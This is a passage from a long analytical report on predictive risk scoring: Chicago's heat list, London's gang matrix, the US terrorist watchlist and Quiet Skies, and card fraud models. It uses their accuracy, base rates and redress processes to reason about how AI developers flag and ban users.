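| Murdered | 1.04 times | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Shot | 0.80 times | 0.37 to 1.7 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 times | 0.64 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 times | 1.2 to 6.7 |

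Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Few people in either group died, so the study was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. But the citywide figures don't suggest that it missed a benefit. After the list appeared, Chicago had about four fewer murders a month. The researchers found even larger falls when they reran the analysis as if the programme had begun in any of the six months before, so the decline had started earlier.

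The list identified people at higher risk of homicide but missed almost all of the victims. Three of the 426 people on it were killed that year, or 0.7%. That is about twice the rate among unlisted people with co-arrest links, and about 24 times the rate among people with an arrest record but no such links. Chicago had 405 homicides in the same period, so even perfect protection for everyone on the list would have prevented fewer than 1% of them.

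A longer list would have included only a few more victims. Over 80% of the people killed had no co-arrest link to an earlier victim, so a model that used only those links could not have singled them out.

The institute later reported that 29% of the 400 highest scorers in an improved version had been involved in gun violence within 18 months, a far better result. Bryan reports in *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that the police dismissed the 2016 study as outdated. The model had changed, but neither the department nor the RAND Corporation, the research organisation it had hired, evaluated versions two to five. By the time RAND published its results on the first version, the police were using the fifth. A developer that updates its classifiers every few months could likewise dismiss every outside test as outdated.

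### A list without a plan

Better predictions wouldn't have helped much unless the police knew what to do with them, and commanders received almost no instructions. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers held commanders to account, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. Where officers acted, they mostly just contacted people on the list. Seven of the 22 districts sent officers to find them, ten told officers to approach them if they noticed them, and five did some of both. Only one district had a formal programme of visits with a representative of a non-profit that arranged services.

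People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have an officer record a meeting with them, but it's hard to see why this would stop anyone from being shot. Shaquon Thomas, a rapper known as Young Pappy, had a score above 500, near the top of the model's scale, and was still fatally shot in 2015, aged 19, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*.

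The list did seem to help the police find suspects. They told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible culprits. This would explain why listed people were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The first version of the list had estimated who might be murdered, so in effect the police were treating potential victims as suspects.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. A simple correction for testing five outcomes raises the p-value from 0.014 to 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also couldn't completely rule out that the programme had somehow caused more shootings. They knew the date of the shooting in only five of the nine cases, and one of those five shootings happened before the list existed.

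If the police did use the list to look for suspects, arrests are not a fair test of its accuracy. Detectives who start with the list will catch more of the shooters on it and may miss others, so the arrests will make the list look more accurate than it is. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it checked a risk score against later bans when the reviewers deciding on those bans could see the score.

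### Stale scores and wide access

The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the police hadn't updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The model's forecasts covered only 18 months, so they expired in early 2018, but the police kept using them for almost another year. People who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores. A small percentage of people had records with impossible entries, such as crimes dated after the person's death or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten.

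The treatment of arrests was a bigger problem. The model counted an arrest in the same way whether a court later convicted the person, acquitted them or never heard the case. An arrest without a conviction could therefore raise someone's score, and if they received a custom notification because of that score, they could face harsher charges the next time the police arrested them. The inspector general recommended that future models distinguish between arrests and convictions. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to remove a flag from an account's score once a reviewer has found it to be false.

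Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was in a gang. These officers took any score as a sign of gang involvement, even though the police gave one to everyone they arrested.

Every officer could look up the scores, whatever their job. The county sheriff also used them, the mayor's office sometimes received them in briefings about shootings, and prosecutors sometimes got them with a defendant's records. But senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. Staff at the outside agencies said they had no guidance on how to use the scores, and the police didn't monitor how those agencies used them.

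The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after the federal money ran out. It had never obtained the model from the institute, so it couldn't have continued alone. The inspector general told the police to delete the scores from their databases and make sure that other agencies could no longer access them, including through old emails. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the report but argued that the police should never have used the models.

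### Better predictions, used to offer help

The idea behind the list was reasonable, because gun violence clusters among people who know each other. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 70% of Chicago's non-fatal shootings took place within networks containing 6% of the population. The Crime and Justice Policy Lab's *Identifying High-Risk Populations for a Public Health Approach to Community Violence Intervention* reports that in many American cities, networks of less than 1% of the population are involved in more than half of homicides. Still, 6% of Chicago is about 160,000 people, most of whom will never be shot.

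A later model picked out a much smaller group at high risk. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used police records on almost 644,000 people and more than 1,400 facts about each. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot within the next 18 months, a rate 106 times the city average. The researchers tested the model on a later period than the one they used to build it.

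The model was designed to predict who would be shot rather than who would be arrested for a shooting. Many shootings never lead to an arrest, so a model trained on arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to suspect. Gunshot victims are easier to count consistently. As a group, the people the model predicted would be shot closely matched the actual victims in race, age and sex, although individual predictions could still be wrong.

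More than 80% of the 500 people weren't shot during the period, and the group included only 2% of the city's shooting victims. Heller and colleagues think the predictions are accurate enough to decide who should be offered a place in a social programme, but not whom the police should watch. Offering a man a job he didn't need does him no harm, although someone else may miss out on the place, but repeated police stops could harm him a great deal. The researchers also point out that a high risk of being shot isn't the same as a high risk of shooting someone, which they had no reliable way to measure.

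Prediction is much harder for AI developers because dangerous users are much rarer than shooting victims. About one Chicagoan in 640 was shot during the test period, whereas the example at the start had one dangerous user in 10 million. In Pollanen's terms, being among the top 500 had a likelihood ratio of about 130. If an AI account in that example were flagged with the same likelihood ratio, the flag would be correct only about once in 80,000 cases.

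A randomised trial tested the use of such predictions to offer help. The programme, READI Chicago, offered men 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble. An algorithm closely related to Heller's chose some of the men, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods chose others, and staff found the rest among people leaving prison or jail. The researchers gave community organisations publicly available information about the men the algorithm had picked, but did not give the police any information. Participation was voluntary.

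Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, randomly assigned 2,456 men to either an offer of a place or a control group. The selection was good at finding men at high risk. Over 20 months, men in the control group were shot or killed 11 times for every 100 men. Just over half of the men offered a place turned up at least once.

The effect on violence is less clear. There was no detectable change in the main measure, which combined being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65% among men who took part, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three outcomes. The police didn't know whom the algorithm had picked, so this figure avoids the problem that made arrests a poor test of the original list.

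Men chosen by outreach workers did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 43%. The drop in arrests remained statistically significant after correction (p = 0.03), while the drop in victimization was borderline (p = 0.08). The improvement was concentrated among men the algorithm also rated as high-risk. The outreach workers seem to have known things that weren't in police records, such as whether a man was ready to change his life, and the algorithm helped identify who was in the most danger. Human judgment helps most when it adds new information, which is also true of reviews of flagged accounts.

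The trial is promising but not conclusive. The University of Washington's *Review of Community Violence Intervention Strategies* (2025) describes it as one of the few randomised trials in the field. Grewal and colleagues later interviewed 99 current and former participants to find out why the programme might work. Their interviews can't show whether the outreach result would recur in another city.

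### Points in Los Angeles, colours in London

Los Angeles used a simpler score that officers could calculate by hand. Its Chronic Offender Program originally gave a person five points each for being in a gang, being on parole or probation, having an arrest involving a handgun, and having a violent crime on their record. It added one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points and circulate bulletins with their photographs, addresses and vehicles.

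In practice, the points often didn't decide who was listed. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that five of the eight areas its investigators visited chose people on informal recommendations from officers. Three of the eight reported calculating points for those people anyway so that they could enter them in the database. Scoring people after choosing them makes an informal judgement look like a measurement. Two areas didn't use points at all, and three listed people who had been arrested only for property crimes, although the programme was meant to reduce violence.

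The bulletins stated that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone didn't justify a stop. But the programme's guidance encouraged officers to seek these people out, and a new stop could add points if the officer's notes connected it with a gun. Being listed led to little or no police contact for most people, often because officers couldn't find them. The department suspended the programme in August 2018 and considered a version in which people could learn that they were listed and appeal. Police Magazine (2019) reported that by April 2019 the police chief planned to scrap the programme.

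London's Metropolitan Police started its Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. It gave each suspected gang member a harm score and a colour of red, amber or green, with green for the lowest risk. Amnesty International counted 3,806 people on it in October 2017 and found that about 40% had a harm score of zero. It's hard to see what the police gained by keeping those people on the list, and being on it could harm them. The force shared the matrix with councils and other public bodies, so a label could affect someone's dealings with officials outside policing.

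In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the matrix didn't clearly distinguish victims from offenders and that the police had shared it too freely. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people the force had already removed from the matrix. A London council circulated an unredacted version, and photographs of it reached gang members through Snapchat. After a legal challenge, the force agreed in 2022 to remove more than 1,000 people in the lowest-risk group. It replaced the matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment in 2024.

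### What the European Union banned

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Examples of these characteristics in the Act's preamble include nationality, place of residence and type of car. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human judgment about someone's involvement in a crime if that judgment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

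The ban's scope depends heavily on the word "solely". A system that rated people as likely terrorists because of their nationality and home address would clearly be illegal. A score based on arrests is harder to classify, because an arrest is verifiable but may be unrelated to any future crime, or even to a past one if the police arrested the wrong person. The wording isn't limited to the police, but it's less clear how far it covers companies that score their own customers. Even if it applies to AI developers, a developer that combined a user's nationality with a flagged request for weapons instructions could argue that it hadn't relied solely on profiling, and the ban sets no limit on how much weight nationality could carry.

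It also covers only predictions that someone will commit a crime, so it doesn't apply to a model that predicts who will be shot. That exclusion is sensible if the prediction leads to a job offer. But the first version of Chicago's list predicted who would be shot, and detectives reportedly searched it for suspects. In Europe, the model might have been legal until the police began using it to judge who was likely to shoot someone.

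## The US terrorist watchlist and the Quiet Skies programme

The American government has searched for terrorists among air travellers since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its problem closely resembles an AI developer's search for people who want to make biological weapons, because attackers are extremely rare, a single success could kill thousands of people, and most of the criteria for suspicion are secret. The terrorist watchlist names people because an agency has information about them individually. Quiet Skies, which ran from 2012 to 2025, used a set of rules about journeys to select travellers whom nobody suspected of anything.

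### Who is on the watchlist

Watchlisting starts when an intelligence agency or the FBI nominates someone, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Nominations linked to international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of the evidence. The FBI alone handles purely domestic cases. The FBI's Threat Screening Center makes the final decision.

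The government usually adds someone to the watchlist on reasonable suspicion that they are engaged in terrorism, have engaged in it or intend to, or have helped or prepared for it. In ordinary American policing, reasonable suspicion is enough for a stop, which usually lasts minutes, but not for an arrest. A watchlist listing can last for years. The standard doesn't require that the person is more likely than not to be a terrorist, so the government could apply it perfectly and still list mostly innocent people.

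The watchlist has several parts, with different consequences for US citizens and permanent residents:

| Part of the list | Who is on it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the test and pose a threat to aircraft, the US or its government sites abroad, or who are capable of a violent attack and pose a threat of carrying one out | No flights to, from or over the US |
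| Selectee List | People who meet the test and some further, secret criteria | Extra searches at airports, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the test but not the Selectee criteria | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the test but don't qualify for the No Fly or Selectee Lists | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or entry |
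| Exceptions | People who don't meet the test but are connected to someone known or suspected | Loss of faster airport screening; for permanent residents, extra immigration checks |

The exceptions mean that someone can be on the terrorist watchlist because of whom they know, even if no one has reasonable grounds to suspect them of terrorism. An AI developer would do much the same if it raised an account's risk score because the user shared a laboratory with someone the developer had banned.

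The Threat Screening Center doesn't publish the size of the list. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, gives about 1.8 million records in November 2022, up from 150,000 in 2004. Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023), which summarises a CBS investigation, puts the total at roughly 2 million a year later. The great majority are foreigners with no known connection to the US. US citizens and permanent residents made up less than 0.5% of the list in 2019. If that share still held when the list reached 2 million, fewer than 10,000 of them were on it.

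The watchlist also affects people outside airports. Agencies check it when they issue passports and visas, grant security clearances, and vet people who want to buy guns or explosives. A police officer who stops a listed driver for speeding is told to approach with caution and contact the Threat Screening Center. The government also shares the information with selected foreign governments and some private organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. The Senate staff report describes harms from repeated screening, including embarrassment, lost job opportunities, and wrongful arrest.

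People on the watchlist usually don't know they are on it. The government's general policy is not to confirm or deny that someone is listed, because a person who knew might change their behaviour, destroy evidence or work out how investigators had found them. OpenAI has a similar reason to keep its thresholds secret. But a user whom OpenAI bans at least knows about the ban, whereas a traveller who keeps getting searched can't tell whether the watchlist is the cause. Most of the searches that the airport security agency assigns in advance are random.

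### An error on a form

Rahinah Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. In January 2005 she went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly home for a conference. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. The police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because her name was on the No Fly List. She was allowed to fly the next day, but the government then revoked her visa and she couldn't return to Stanford.

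Ibrahim sued in 2006. The government fought the case for eight years, partly by arguing that the evidence was a state secret. It twice persuaded the trial court to dismiss large parts of the case, before an appeal court revived them. In 2013, her lawyers questioned the FBI agent who had nominated her and found that he had put her on the No Fly List by accident. The nomination form required agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear, and he had filled it in the wrong way round. He didn't know about his mistake until her lawyers questioned him, almost nine years after he made it.

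Judge William Alsup ruled for her in January 2014 and compared the error to a surgeon amputating the wrong digit. The government had conceded by then that she posed no threat to national security. Alsup ordered it to trace the mistake through its databases and correct every record that relied on it, because the original entry had spread from one agency to another and affected later decisions about her visa.

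Ibrahim's difficulties continued after the government took her off the No Fly List. It moved her on and off other parts of the watchlist, and in 2009 it listed her again under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion test. A developer could quite easily cause a user similar difficulties after correcting a mistaken flag if it had passed the flag to another company or to the police and corrected only its own copy.

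### Slow removal

Most mistakes are less dramatic than Ibrahim's. People may share a name or birth date with someone on the list, or the information against them may turn out to be false. Others once belonged on the list but have since cut ties with a suspect. An agency has to notice the change and request their removal, and agencies have often been slow to do so.

The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed closed FBI cases in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). The FBI had not removed the subject from the watchlist on time in 72% of them, and had not removed the subject at all in 8%. The problem persisted in 2023, when officials told CBS that some people on the list should probably come off it but that there weren't enough staff to audit every file regularly, Axios reported.

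GAO made 24 recommendations in March 2025, including an annual review of the National Counterterrorism Center's nominations of Americans, deadlines for removing or changing records, and a way to monitor whether the Threat Screening Center completes its regular reviews on schedule. The agencies accepted all those addressed to them but had carried out only one by August.

A recent case suggests that the FBI can still list people on thin evidence. *FBI Improperly Surveilled Catholic School Teacher for Two Years, Senate Report Details* (Lucas, 2026), an article in the conservative *Daily Signal*, describes documents about a Texas teacher married to a federal air marshal. According to the Senate committee that published them, the FBI put her on the watchlist and monitored her for nearly two years because of unverified information connected with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The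 committee's Republican leaders had a political interest in the case. The teacher was also unusually well connected through her husband, and most people listed on similar evidence would struggle to get a Senate committee to investigate.

### What travellers can find out

Travellers who think the list has caused them trouble can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Officials check applicants against the watchlist and, if there is a match, ask the agencies involved to review the record. The applicant then gets a letter, which may state that the government has made any necessary changes but usually doesn't reveal whether the person was ever listed. Travellers whom screeners have confused with a suspect can get a number to enter when booking flights, to prevent further mix-ups.

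US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made about 20,000 applications between December 2021 and September 2023. Of these, 289 (1.5%) were related to the watchlist.

| Result of watchlist-related applications | People |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 |
| Never on the list, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 |

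Of the 268 applicants who were on the list, 97 (about 36%) had their status removed or reduced. The success rate for appeals against Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 was much lower, at 10.6%, though the two groups of applicants are very different. The 36% figure suggests that the government's regular reviews had missed many people who no longer met the criteria. Those who never applied would have had to wait for the next review. The figure isn't an error rate for the whole list, because people with good reason to complain may be more likely to apply, and some of those removed may have belonged on the list originally.

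People on the No Fly List have slightly stronger rights. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the redress process was unconstitutional because it gave them no meaningful way to contest their listing. The government now tells Americans who apply for redress after being refused boarding whether they are on the list, and they can ask for the reasons. Where secrecy allows, they get a summary of the reasons and can submit evidence in reply. The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, makes the final decision.

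Only nine people got as far as asking for more information in the period GAO studied. The government moved one of them to a less restrictive part of the list, and the other eight cases were still open when that period ended. One person asked for a final administrative decision and stayed on the list.

A listed person can also sue, but for years the government could often end a case by taking the person off the list. The Supreme Court made that harder in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan in 2010 about his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He said they told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant, which he refused to do. He also alleged that the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned him for 106 days and that his interrogators there told him the FBI had requested it.

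Fikre sued in 2013, and the government removed him from the list in 2016 without explaining why it had listed him. It then asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that his removal had resolved it. An official declared that the government would not list him again "based on the currently available information".

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this wasn't enough. The government had to show that it couldn't reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct Fikre was complaining about. The government's declaration didn't rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court allowed his case to continue without deciding whether the original listing was lawful.

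The ruling binds the government, not private companies, but the same problem can arise when a developer restores a banned account without explaining the ban. A virologist who gets an account back doesn't know which questions caused the ban, and may avoid legitimate ones for fear of being banned again.

### Quiet Skies

On 25 December 2009, a passenger who wasn't on the watchlist tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. In response, the TSA began using rules to find potentially dangerous passengers whom no agency had listed (GAO, *Aviation Security*, 2019).

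Analysts searched recent intelligence for features that might indicate a threat and based rules on them. A rule might select, for example, passengers in a certain age range flying from a particular country. A computer checked the passport, address and travel data of people about to fly to the US against the rules, and those who matched were patted down and searched for explosives. The Quiet Skies rules extended these searches to the traveller's later flights, including domestic ones, for a fixed period or number of flights.

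From March 2018 the TSA also tried to put air marshals on as many of these flights as possible. The marshals noted whether the passenger was fidgeting, sweating, trembling or staring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020). GAO (2017) had already found that the TSA lacked valid evidence for most of the behavioural signs it used in another screening programme. The marshals filed a report after each flight, but the analysts who wrote the rules didn't regularly read these reports, so they missed a chance to learn which rules kept selecting harmless people.

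The TSA had four screening categories and put Quiet Skies passengers in the "high risk" one, alongside people on the Selectee List, although nobody had determined that the Quiet Skies passengers were high-risk. An AI developer could create the same confusion if it gave the same label to accounts with suspicious messages and accounts that only resembled them.

GAO found weak controls on changes to the rules. Lawyers and senior officials were supposed to approve each change in writing before it took effect, except in an emergency, when the paperwork could follow. TSA officials estimated that there had been only one emergency in three years, but that they had made about 90% of changes after verbal approval and written the memos afterwards. A software error kept 808 people on the Quiet Skies list after they should have left it. The TSA noticed the problem because it monitored the size of the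 list.

The TSA never established whether Quiet Skies worked. DHS OIG (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the agency had no performance goals or measures to demonstrate the programme's effectiveness. The TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, disagreed, replying that 58 people selected under the programme between 2014 and 2020 were later added to the No Fly List. He said this made selected travellers about 30 times as likely to be high risk as a random passenger.

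This defence has several problems. TSA officials had told GAO a year earlier that such a count was hard to interpret without the equivalent rate for other passengers, and the Los Angeles Times report doesn't explain how Pekoske arrived at 30. Being added to a watchlist also doesn't prove that someone is a terrorist. As with the arrests in Chicago, the extra scrutiny may itself have made officials more likely to list someone.

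Even if the figure is correct, it is far too low for a threat this rare. Suppose that one passenger in 100,000 is a real danger. If selected passengers are 30 times as likely to be dangerous, only about one in 3,300 of them is. That might justify a quick bag search, but it is hard to justify having air marshals watch thousands of harmless passengers for each dangerous one.

Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, ended Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. Her department said the programme had "failed to stop a single terrorist attack" while costing $200 million a year, according to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*. The House Oversight Committee (2025) gives the same annual cost.

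Noem also accused the Biden administration of using the programme against political opponents and exempting its friends. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, made a similar accusation in a statement published by the Office of Sen. Rand Paul. She had said in 2024 that air marshals were following her. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said Noem was lying (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025). It was hard for outsiders to tell who was right because the rules were secret and changes were routinely approved verbally. A developer that bans a politician or an activist under secret criteria could face the same accusation and would need good records to answer it.

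### Too few attacks to learn from

Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, had predicted this kind of failure. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), they argued that software can't learn to identify terrorists because there are too few examples. Companies can predict which customers will respond to an advert because they have data on millions of past customers, and a wrong guess costs little more than postage. Major terrorist attacks happen only once every few years and each differs from the last, so a profile of the 2001 hijackers would have been little help in finding the man with explosives in his underwear.

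They thought investigators should begin with a known suspect and follow that person's connections. The CIA knew before September 2001 that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and that at least one had entered the US. Both lived there under their own names, and records such as shared addresses connected them to several of the other hijackers.

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). Its committee called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It accepted that data mining could help analysts decide which leads to pursue, as long as people checked the results before the government acted against anyone.

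Defenders of watchlists can reply that this argument applies to Quiet Skies but not to the watchlist. An intercepted message to a bomb-maker is specific evidence about one person, and it can be strong even if nobody has carried out a similar attack. The 2009 attempt supports this reply. The bomber's father had warned officials at the American embassy in Nigeria about his son's extremism the month before. The government had better evidence than any rule about ages and airports could have provided, but it didn't put the son on the watchlist.

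The reply is convincing only when the evidence is specific. It doesn't cover Ibrahim's case or the cases of people listed because of an acquaintance.

Deterrence is harder to measure, because a terrorist who expects a search may abandon the plan without anyone recording it. Officials told GAO in 2017 that deterring attacks was one of the air marshals' main contributions, but the TSA had no data on whether they did so. Because attempts are so rare, even a perfect programme could go many years without stopping one, so Noem's figure of zero is weak evidence that Quiet Skies was useless. But the programme could hardly have deterred attacks during its first six years, because the public didn't know it existed until *The Boston Globe* revealed it in 2018.

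AI developers are in a somewhat better position than the TSA because they can read what users ask for. A classifier can recognise a request to hide a DNA order from a supplier's safety screening by its content, even without examples of real bioterrorists' accounts. Such a request is closer to the specific evidence that Jonas and Harper preferred. Their objection still applies to a score meant to infer bad intentions from a pattern of dual-use questions, because developers have almost no confirmed cases from which to learn that pattern.

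Developers can also observe a little of the deterrence that airports can't, because they can see whether dangerous questions from an account stop after a refusal or a warning. But they can't tell whether the user gave up or switched to a competitor's model, as the operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case did.

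## Payment fraud scores and bank account closures

Banks have used software to look for card fraud since the late 1990s. Unlike the police, airport security or AI developers, banks usually find out when they have wrongly trusted someone, because customers report payments they didn't make. Banks know much less about their mistakes when they judge a customer instead of a payment. If a bank closes an account because it suspects money laundering, it may never learn whether it was right, and the customer may never learn the reason.

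### From the checkout to the dispute

Suppose Elena buys a €400 camera online. Her bank has to decide almost immediately whether the person using her card is her. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the payment company Ant International that must make the whole decision within 250 milliseconds.

The software first collects features, which are facts about the payment and the card's history. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues generated more than 200 for each payment in a study with the Spanish bank BBVA (*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, 2017). Some describe the payment itself, such as the amount, the currency and whether the customer is physically present. Others summarise the card's past, such as its average payment, the usual time of day and the number of countries where someone has used it. Together, these features can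 help identify unusual payments, such as a €400 camera bought at three in the morning with a card normally used for groceries at noon.

A model then turns the features into a score. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), the score is the estimated probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank compares the score with one or more thresholds to decide whether to approve the payment, decline it or ask Elena to confirm it, for example with a code sent to her phone.

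If the bank approves a payment that Elena didn't make, she will probably notice it on her statement and dispute it. Her bank may then refund her and reclaim the money from the shop's bank, which is called a chargeback. The bank also learns from the dispute that the payment was fraudulent, and can use that information to train the next version of the model.

This ground truth isn't perfect. Wedge and colleagues had 122,913 reports of card fraud but could match only 111,897 to a payment, because the reports didn't include transaction numbers. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely read their statements. The bank therefore records some fraud as genuine spending. Other customers dispute payments they did make, out of forgetfulness or dishonesty.

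### Most alarms are still false

In 2024, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made with European cards were fraudulent, or one in 6,500 (0.015%). Fraud was much more common in remote payments, such as online purchases, at about one in 1,470 (0.068%). These official figures come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compile from data that payment companies have to submit. In Britain, criminals stole £594.9 million through card fraud in 2025 and banks stopped another £1.33 billion, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

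Fraud is rare among card payments, but still about 1,500 times as common as dangerous users were in the opening example (one in 10 million). Even so, most flagged payments are probably genuine.

Researchers often test fraud models on data with far more fraud than a bank sees, as in the tests of AI monitoring described earlier. At a recall of 89%, the model built by Wedge and colleagues had a precision of 41%, compared with about 12% for BBVA's existing system. But they tested it only on cards with at least one fraud, so about 2.3% of the test payments were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% (one in 7,350) in BBVA's full data.

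A more recent model, in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), had a precision of almost 86% but caught only 28% of the fraud. About 3.4% of its test payments were fraudulent. The last column of the table shows what each system's precision would be at the European fraud rate for remote payments, if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

| System | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 0.068% of payments were fraudulent |
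|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system in 2017 | 89% | 16% | 12% | 0.4% |
| Wedge and colleagues' model | 89% | 3.0% | 41% | 2% |
| *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* | 28% | 0.17% | 86% | 10% |

The recalculated figures for the first two systems are probably too pessimistic, because cards with no history of fraud may produce fewer false alarms, and a bank would choose a stricter threshold if it had to act on every flag. But the 86% and the 10% describe the same model, and only the 10% is much use to a customer trying to interpret an alarm on an ordinary online purchase.

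Ant International's results lead to a similar estimate. Han and colleagues report that the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores contained 29.79% of the fraud. They don't give the overall fraud rate. If it matched the European rate for remote payments, 680 out of a million payments would be fraudulent. Flagging the 5,000 payments with the highest scores would catch about 203 of those frauds, along with about 4,800 genuine payments, for a precision of 4%.

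Other companies publish even less. *PRAGMA* (2026), which describes a model from the financial company Revolut, reports 16.7% higher precision and 64.7% higher recall than an earlier fraud model. Revolut withholds the actual figures for commercial reasons, so precision might have risen from 6% to 7% or from 60% to 70%.

### When a bank should decline a payment

A bank can tolerate many false alarms because each one costs so little. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraudulent payment, and C the cost of declining a genuine one. Declining is cheaper on average when

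p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

For Elena's camera, L is €400. Suppose C is €20, to cover the lost fee, a call to customer service and the chance that she starts using another bank's card. The threshold is then 20/420, or about 4.8%. If the bank declined payments with exactly that probability of fraud, it would decline 20 genuine payments for every fraudulent one and break even.

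The bank can also ask Elena to confirm the payment. Suppose each request costs €1 in delay and abandoned purchases, and one fraudster in ten gets past it. The table compares the three options when the model's estimated probability of fraud is 3%.

| Action | Cost if fraudulent | Cost if genuine | Average cost at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | €400 | €0 | €12.00 |
| Decline | €0 | €20 | €19.40 |
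| Ask for confirmation | €41 | €1 | €2.20 |

With these numbers, the bank should approve the payment if the probability of fraud is below about 0.3%, decline it above about 32%, and ask in between. Without the option to ask, it should decline every payment above 4.8%. A cheap check therefore spares many genuine customers a refusal, as long as it separates them from fraudsters.

The rule also explains why higher precision isn't always better. Wedge and colleagues first set their model to catch 89% of frauds, regardless of size. It produced 81% fewer false alarms than BBVA's existing system, but they estimated that it would have cost the bank more, about €678,000 compared with €445,000 on 1.85 million payments. The model missed only slightly more frauds than the existing system, but the frauds it missed were much larger.

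They then multiplied each probability by the amount of the payment before applying the threshold. The estimated cost fell to €255,000. Precision also fell, from 41% to about 22%, because the model now flagged large payments that were less likely to be fraudulent. It still produced 54% fewer false alarms than the old system.

C is the hardest number to choose. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of wrongly declined sales would be lost to the card and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on those. For Elena's camera, that comes to €3.50 and gives a threshold of 0.9%. This leaves out the shop's lost sale, Elena's embarrassment or annoyance, and any later loss of business, although Wedge and colleagues cite an industry study in which 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a decline. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* argues, by contrast, that losing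 a customer's future business can far outweigh a single fraud. If C were €400, the threshold would be 50%. A company that counts only its own immediate costs will decline far too many payments.

AI developers face the same temptation when they ban a single subscriber, and they have a worse problem with L. Suppose that a wrongful ban does €50,000 of harm, that a biological attack would do €1 trillion of harm, and that a ban would certainly prevent it. The threshold for a ban is then about one in 20 million. A user chosen at random from the example at the start has a one in 10 million chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold, so under this rule the developer would ban everyone.

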